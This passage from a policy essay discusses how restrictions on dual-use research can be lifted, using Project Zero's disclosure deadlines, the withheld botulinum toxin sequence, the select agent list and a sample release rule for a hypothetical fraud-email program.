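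Nuclear secrecy was also backed by a physical barrier. Someone who learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to this material, but they expect AI development to become possible on less specialised hardware. That makes secrecy about methods more valuable, because fewer other barriers remain, but harder to maintain, because more people can rediscover a method and use it. They conclude that enforcement would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, without a robust classification scheme. Enforcement might be nearly as difficult even with such a scheme.

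Much of the relevant research is already public, and laboratories in other countries keep publishing more. An American law could not recall those papers or stop those laboratories. The Manhattan Project also started from decades of open physics, but the government then employed most of the people who knew how to take the next step and could keep them at guarded sites. AI companies employ researchers from many countries, who change jobs and go home. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the order covered some of the company's own staff. A secrecy law that required clearances could bar whole research teams from their own work.

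Recent federal policy has relied more on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks AI developers to share certain new models with the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order does not cover papers.

If Congress wanted to restrict papers, the 30-day rule in Obama's order would be a better starting point than automatic secrecy. Under a law modeled on that rule, a named official could order the hospital team to delay posting its program for writing fraudulent emails. She would have a month to show what harm she expected, and if she missed the deadline, the team could publish. A court might still strike down the delay as a prior restraint. Under a born-secret rule, the team might have broken the law just by showing the program to the companies that build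 email filters, and it would have to wait, with no deadline, for an official to say that it hadn't.

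## How a restriction is lowered

Most US government secrets are classified until a date fixed in advance. A restriction on research outside government can also end on a fixed date, or it can end when an agreed event happens, when evidence meets published criteria, or when a reader successfully challenges it. In every case, somebody must notice that the restriction is due to end, and must have both the material and the authority to release it.

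### Release on a fixed date

Computer-security researchers routinely work with deadlines. Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for flaws in widely used software and reports them to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor has 90 days from the report to offer users a fix. If it does, the team gives users 30 days to install the fix and then publishes the details of the flaw.

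| What the vendor does | When the details become public |
|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Fixes the flaw on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Misses the deadline | Day 90 |
| Asks for extra time and fixes the flaw by day 104 | Day 120, if Project Zero agrees |
| Fixes within 7 days a flaw that attackers are already using | 30 days after the fix |

The vendor and Project Zero can agree to publish sooner, but the policy doesn't let the vendor delay publication beyond the short extension. This works because Project Zero has the details and wants to publish them, so a vendor can't keep them secret longer by doing nothing.

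A 90-day deadline suits a flaw that one company can fix. It would have been too short for the Microsoft-led protein study, because the details would have come out after three months, while the team and its partners spent ten months repairing DNA-screening software. For the fraud program, the hospital team would have to decide how many companies to wait for, because many build email filters.

Willis (2025) announced in July that Big Sleep, an AI bug-finding project run by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, would join a trial of earlier public notices. In the trial, Google names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The trial left the 90-day and 30-day disclosure periods unchanged.

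Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page still gives a 90-day deadline for flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026. Faster discovery could be a reason to shorten the deadline, since an attacker with a similar tool could find the flaw while the vendor is still working on it. But if vendors also receive more reports because of AI tools, a shorter deadline would leave them less time for each.

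### Release when a treatment works

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health described what they believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than forty years, found in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the antitoxins the team tried did not stop this one.

The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery of a new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, which the journal's rules would normally have required. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the plan was to publish the sequence once an antitoxin existed. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use* that they knew of no earlier life-science paper that had left out data for security reasons.

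Accounts differed on who had decided to withhold the sequence. The journal's editors wrote that the authors had received approval after consulting federal agencies, and the California department told reporters that the agencies had wanted the sequence withheld. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reported that withholding it had been Arnon's idea, and the department corrected its statement. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote on behalf of the US health department that the government had neither reviewed the manuscripts nor recommended withholding the sequence. It also had no authority to approve or block their submission.

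The condition for release soon proved hard to meet, because other scientists could not test a treatment without the bacterium that made the toxin, and Arnon was reluctant to share it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, first asked him for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Arnon therefore had considerable control over whether anyone could meet the condition for ending his own restriction. Secrecy about the sequence made the problem worse because, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, it reduced the number of groups that could work on a treatment.

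Other scientists eventually sequenced the bacterium again. *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014), a paper mostly by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), made the genome public on 11 December 2014. A week later, Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the antitoxin in the government's stockpile worked against the toxin in mice. The CDC and the University of Wisconsin published the full evidence in June 2015.

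The sequence therefore came out about six months before the study that was supposed to justify its release. This was less reckless than it looks because the FDA had consulted the CDC and knew of its promising early results, according to CIDRAP. The CDC study's lead author guessed that the California team got a different result because it used an older and perhaps weaker antitoxin.

By December 2014 the California department had handed decisions about the bacterium and its sequence to the federal government, so it could no longer end the restriction it had started. In August 2021 Arnon's group published its own complete genome of the strain in *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2021).

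The condition was also vague, because the editors had spoken of "appropriate countermeasures" without saying how well a treatment had to work. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise the standard toxins. Someone who wanted to keep the sequence secret could have argued that these antitoxins weren't good enough.

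In 2013, one of the journal's referees advised the authors to wait a year or two and then publish everything. Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu paper had caused the dispute of 2011, also asked the journalist Helen Branswell why the authors were in a hurry. But the editors felt doctors and scientists needed to know about the toxin promptly.

Paul Keim, a former chair of the board that reviewed the bird flu papers, thought the authors could have shared the sequence confidentially with other laboratories. To stop scientists from using secrecy against their competitors, he suggested that a third party with no conflict of interest hold such data, or that a "sunset clause" require its eventual release.

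An event works better as a trigger for lowering a restriction if the authors specify how to test for it and give the material to someone who can run the test. The hospital team could promise to release its program once an independent laboratory finds that the three most popular filters catch 95% of the program's emails. The laboratory would need the program from the first day, and the team should set a date for reconsidering the restriction in case the filters never get that good. Microsoft has promised to open its restricted protein data when the risks subside, but it specified neither a test nor a date.

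### Release when the evidence meets set criteria

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that it considers a serious threat to public health. The list controls who may hold these agents, not who may read about them, but it shows how a restriction can persist when officials have published criteria for imposing it and none for removing it.

*Trimming tiers* (2025), a study from Georgetown University, describes how the list grew from 46 entries in 1996 to 79 by 2008. A 2010 executive order led the government to cut the list to 66 and put the 13 most dangerous in a stricter category, Tier 1. The government has changed Tier 1 only twice since, both times by adding to it. It had published twenty criteria for judging whether an agent belonged in Tier 1, but none for removing one.

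No agent has left Tier 1, although the study found that treatments are available for 73% of Tier 1 agents and only 12.5% of the others. This difference is probably because governments spend most on the diseases they fear most. Some agents may still belong in Tier 1, since Tier 1 agents kill 48% of untreated victims on average, twice the figure for the rest of the list. The study also counted a treatment as effective even if it lowered mortality by only 5%.

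The study proposes setting thresholds for each agent. A better vaccine might meet one, and so might evidence that infection takes a larger dose than experts had assumed. The government would consider moving an agent out of Tier 1 if it met at least one threshold, and removing it from the list if it met three. Officials would still need to make the decision, because one excellent vaccine may matter more than three small improvements.

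Someone also has to produce the evidence for lowering a restriction. Security rules make research on select agents expensive, so fewer laboratories do the experiments that might show the rules are no longer necessary. The study recommends that the government fund those experiments first.

A restriction can be hard to lower even when the criteria are clear. American drug regulators publish the factors they use to decide how tightly to control a drug, but loosening the controls is still difficult, partly because it can require large clinical trials. The study presents the endangered species list as a better model, because officials use the same criteria to add and remove a species. A scheme for AI research could likewise use the same criteria to impose and lower a restriction, and could set aside money at the start for the tests needed to lower it.

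### A challenge from someone who can't see the material

Some proposals, including Navaie's, let readers challenge a restriction. But a reader who hasn't seen the material can hardly show that it is harmless.

Two botulinum experts faced this problem. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the journal that nobody without the bacterium or its sequence could properly judge whether the toxin was new. The editors forwarded his letter to the California department, which chose not to reply. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School suspected that the toxin was only a hybrid of known types. NPR reported that when he asked Arnon for the sequence, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel's suspicion was correct, but he couldn't test it without the sequence. He later co-authored the FDA paper that published the genome.

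In such a case, a cleared advocate could argue on the reader's behalf to whoever decides. The custodian would first vet the advocate for access to the restricted material. Rummel could have explained what a hybrid would look like, and the advocate could have checked the sequence for one.

After seeing the material, the advocate can't discuss it freely with the reader, so the reader may never learn that the advocate has misunderstood something. To reduce this risk, the reader could explain the argument in full beforehand and later answer written questions that the custodian has checked for secrets. It may also be hard to find an advocate who knows the science and is neither a friend nor a rival of the authors.

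A public summary gives readers something specific to dispute. Project Zero's early notices are very short summaries of this kind. They name the product and the deadline but omit technical details and code that demonstrates the flaw, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*.

A useful summary of a restricted study would also describe the kind of artefact withheld, the harm the authors fear and the evidence that would change their minds. If the hospital team wrote that "common filters miss most of the program's emails", a filter company could offer its latest version for testing. The team would have to word the summary carefully, because fraudsters could also learn from it that common filters have a weakness.

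Anyone can challenge a restriction without an advocate or a summary by pointing out that a review date has passed, that a panel member works for the authors, or that another group has already published the same method.

### Rediscovery and leaks

A restriction usually protects little once another group has published the same result, but how much it still protects depends on who might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely misusers are a few highly skilled groups, a hazardous result that is easy to rediscover can be shared widely, because those groups probably know it already. If the likely misusers are many and unskilled, publicity is riskier, because most of them would never work it out themselves. The fraud program belongs to the second case, so a well-documented release from the hospital team would help more criminals than a rough copy on an obscure website.

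The original authors can also reveal whether a leaked copy is genuine, which the copy alone doesn't show. Suppose five programs appear online, each supposedly the hospital team's, and only one works. A fraudster has to test them all unless the team announces which one is real.

The wartime graphite measurements suggest how valuable such confirmation could be. The German physicists had measured graphite incorrectly, so they might have dismissed a rumour that it was suitable for a reactor, but a paper with the correct figures might have persuaded them.

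A custodian may have good reason not to comment on a leak. But its approved readers, who have promised confidentiality, would then be unable to discuss what everyone else was reading. Releasing them from that promise after the leak would in effect confirm that the copy was real. The custodian could avoid this by writing the agreements from the start so that readers may always discuss published material, as long as they don't say whether it matches the restricted version.

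A leak should prompt a quick review but shouldn't end a restriction automatically, because then anyone who wanted the material released could force its release by leaking part of it. Project Zero's policy is a good model for speed. Its disclosure deadline drops from 90 days to 7 when the team finds that attackers are already using a flaw. By then, secrecy mostly keeps the details from people who could use them to defend themselves.

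The law can also require the release of restricted material. Arnon worried that anyone could request the toxin's sequence under California's public records act. He told the journal's editors that his team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives. An expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted thought it very difficult to control information further once the government has it, even on a need-to-know basis. A custodian should find out which disclosure laws apply before it accepts the files. It should also keep a secure copy in case the research team deletes material that could later be released.

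### What more capable AI changes

More capable AI probably shortens the useful life of many restrictions, because a withheld method stays secret only until somebody else works it out. The Microsoft-led team believed a person with the right tools and skills could repeat its protein experiment within a few hours.

Trained models also become easier to reproduce. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, a team four years later would need only about a sixty-fourth as much, after six halvings. These figures show that repeating a result can take little time or computing power, but they don't measure how often anyone independently rediscovers a withheld result.

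AI may also help defenders finish sooner, for instance by fixing software flaws as quickly as other tools find them. A restriction could become unnecessary as well as ineffective within a year or two, and either possibility is a reason to choose an early review date.

More capable AI can also make an old public paper more dangerous. Lewis and colleagues warned in 2018 that information can become more hazardous when a technique gets cheaper, and gave the example of building organisms from their published genomes. The 2025 protein study and the further training of Evo 2, which Bloomfield and colleagues described in 2026, are more direct evidence. In both, researchers used AI to get potentially dangerous designs or predictions from existing biological data.

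It is too late to restrict data that has been public for years, so defenders have to rely on measures such as better screening. Before releasing material that is still restricted, a reviewer should consider what people could do with it using the tools they are likely to have in five years, because it will still be public then. If the reviewer concludes that the material won't stay secret and is becoming more dangerous, it is best to use the remaining time to build defences.

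### A worked rule for one paper

The following rule is only an illustration. It covers the hospital team's program for writing fraudulent emails, but not the dataset, because the personal details in it won't become harmless after a year.

1. The team gives its reviewers the program a week before posting it.
2. Any reviewer may impose a 30-day hold by writing down who could misuse the program and how. Nobody may impose another hold without new evidence.
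3. A panel of three people with no stake in the study must confirm the restriction within those 30 days, or the hold lapses.
4. A confirmed restriction lapses at its review date, at most a year later, unless the panel renews it and gives reasons based on current evidence.
5. A custodian keeps a copy and posts the program when a hold or restriction lapses.

Suppose an author, a doctoral student, wants to post the program tonight because she has a job interview tomorrow. If she follows the first step, a reviewer has a week to stop her. If she posts the program without telling anybody, a hold can take down her copy but not the copies other people have made. The university could let only the custodian post code on the team's website, but she could still post it on her own website.

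Suppose a timid reviewer sees 50 harmless programs a year and places holds on ten of them. If the panel takes the full 30 days to reject each hold, the holds delay those ten programs by a total of 300 days. If instead he could restrict programs and nobody could release them, 50 harmless programs would be restricted after five years.

The ban on repeated holds prevents twelve nervous reviewers from taking turns to keep one harmless program closed for almost a year. A timid panel would be harder to deal with, because it could renew a restriction every year, as defence agencies do with secrecy orders on patents. Replacing some of the panel's members before each renewal would help.

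If the panel doesn't meet, the custodian posts the held program after 30 days, even if it is dangerous. Suppose the panel fails to meet on one hold in ten, and one held program in twenty is dangerous. Out of 200 holds, 20 would lapse, and the custodian would release 19 harmless programs and one dangerous one. If holds continued until the panel met, all 20 would stay closed, perhaps for good. Letting holds lapse is the better default unless releasing a dangerous program is more than 19 times as bad as keeping a harmless one closed.

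That default may be acceptable for the fraud program, but it would be terrible for instructions that could start a pandemic. For those, the hold should continue while a named substitute panel takes over the review. The panel should have its own deadline, and a senior official should have to explain any further delay.

The default also gives an employer that wants a quick release a reason to keep the panel from meeting. Someone other than the employer should therefore appoint the panel's members and schedule its meetings, and the custodian should publish how many holds lapsed because the panel never voted.
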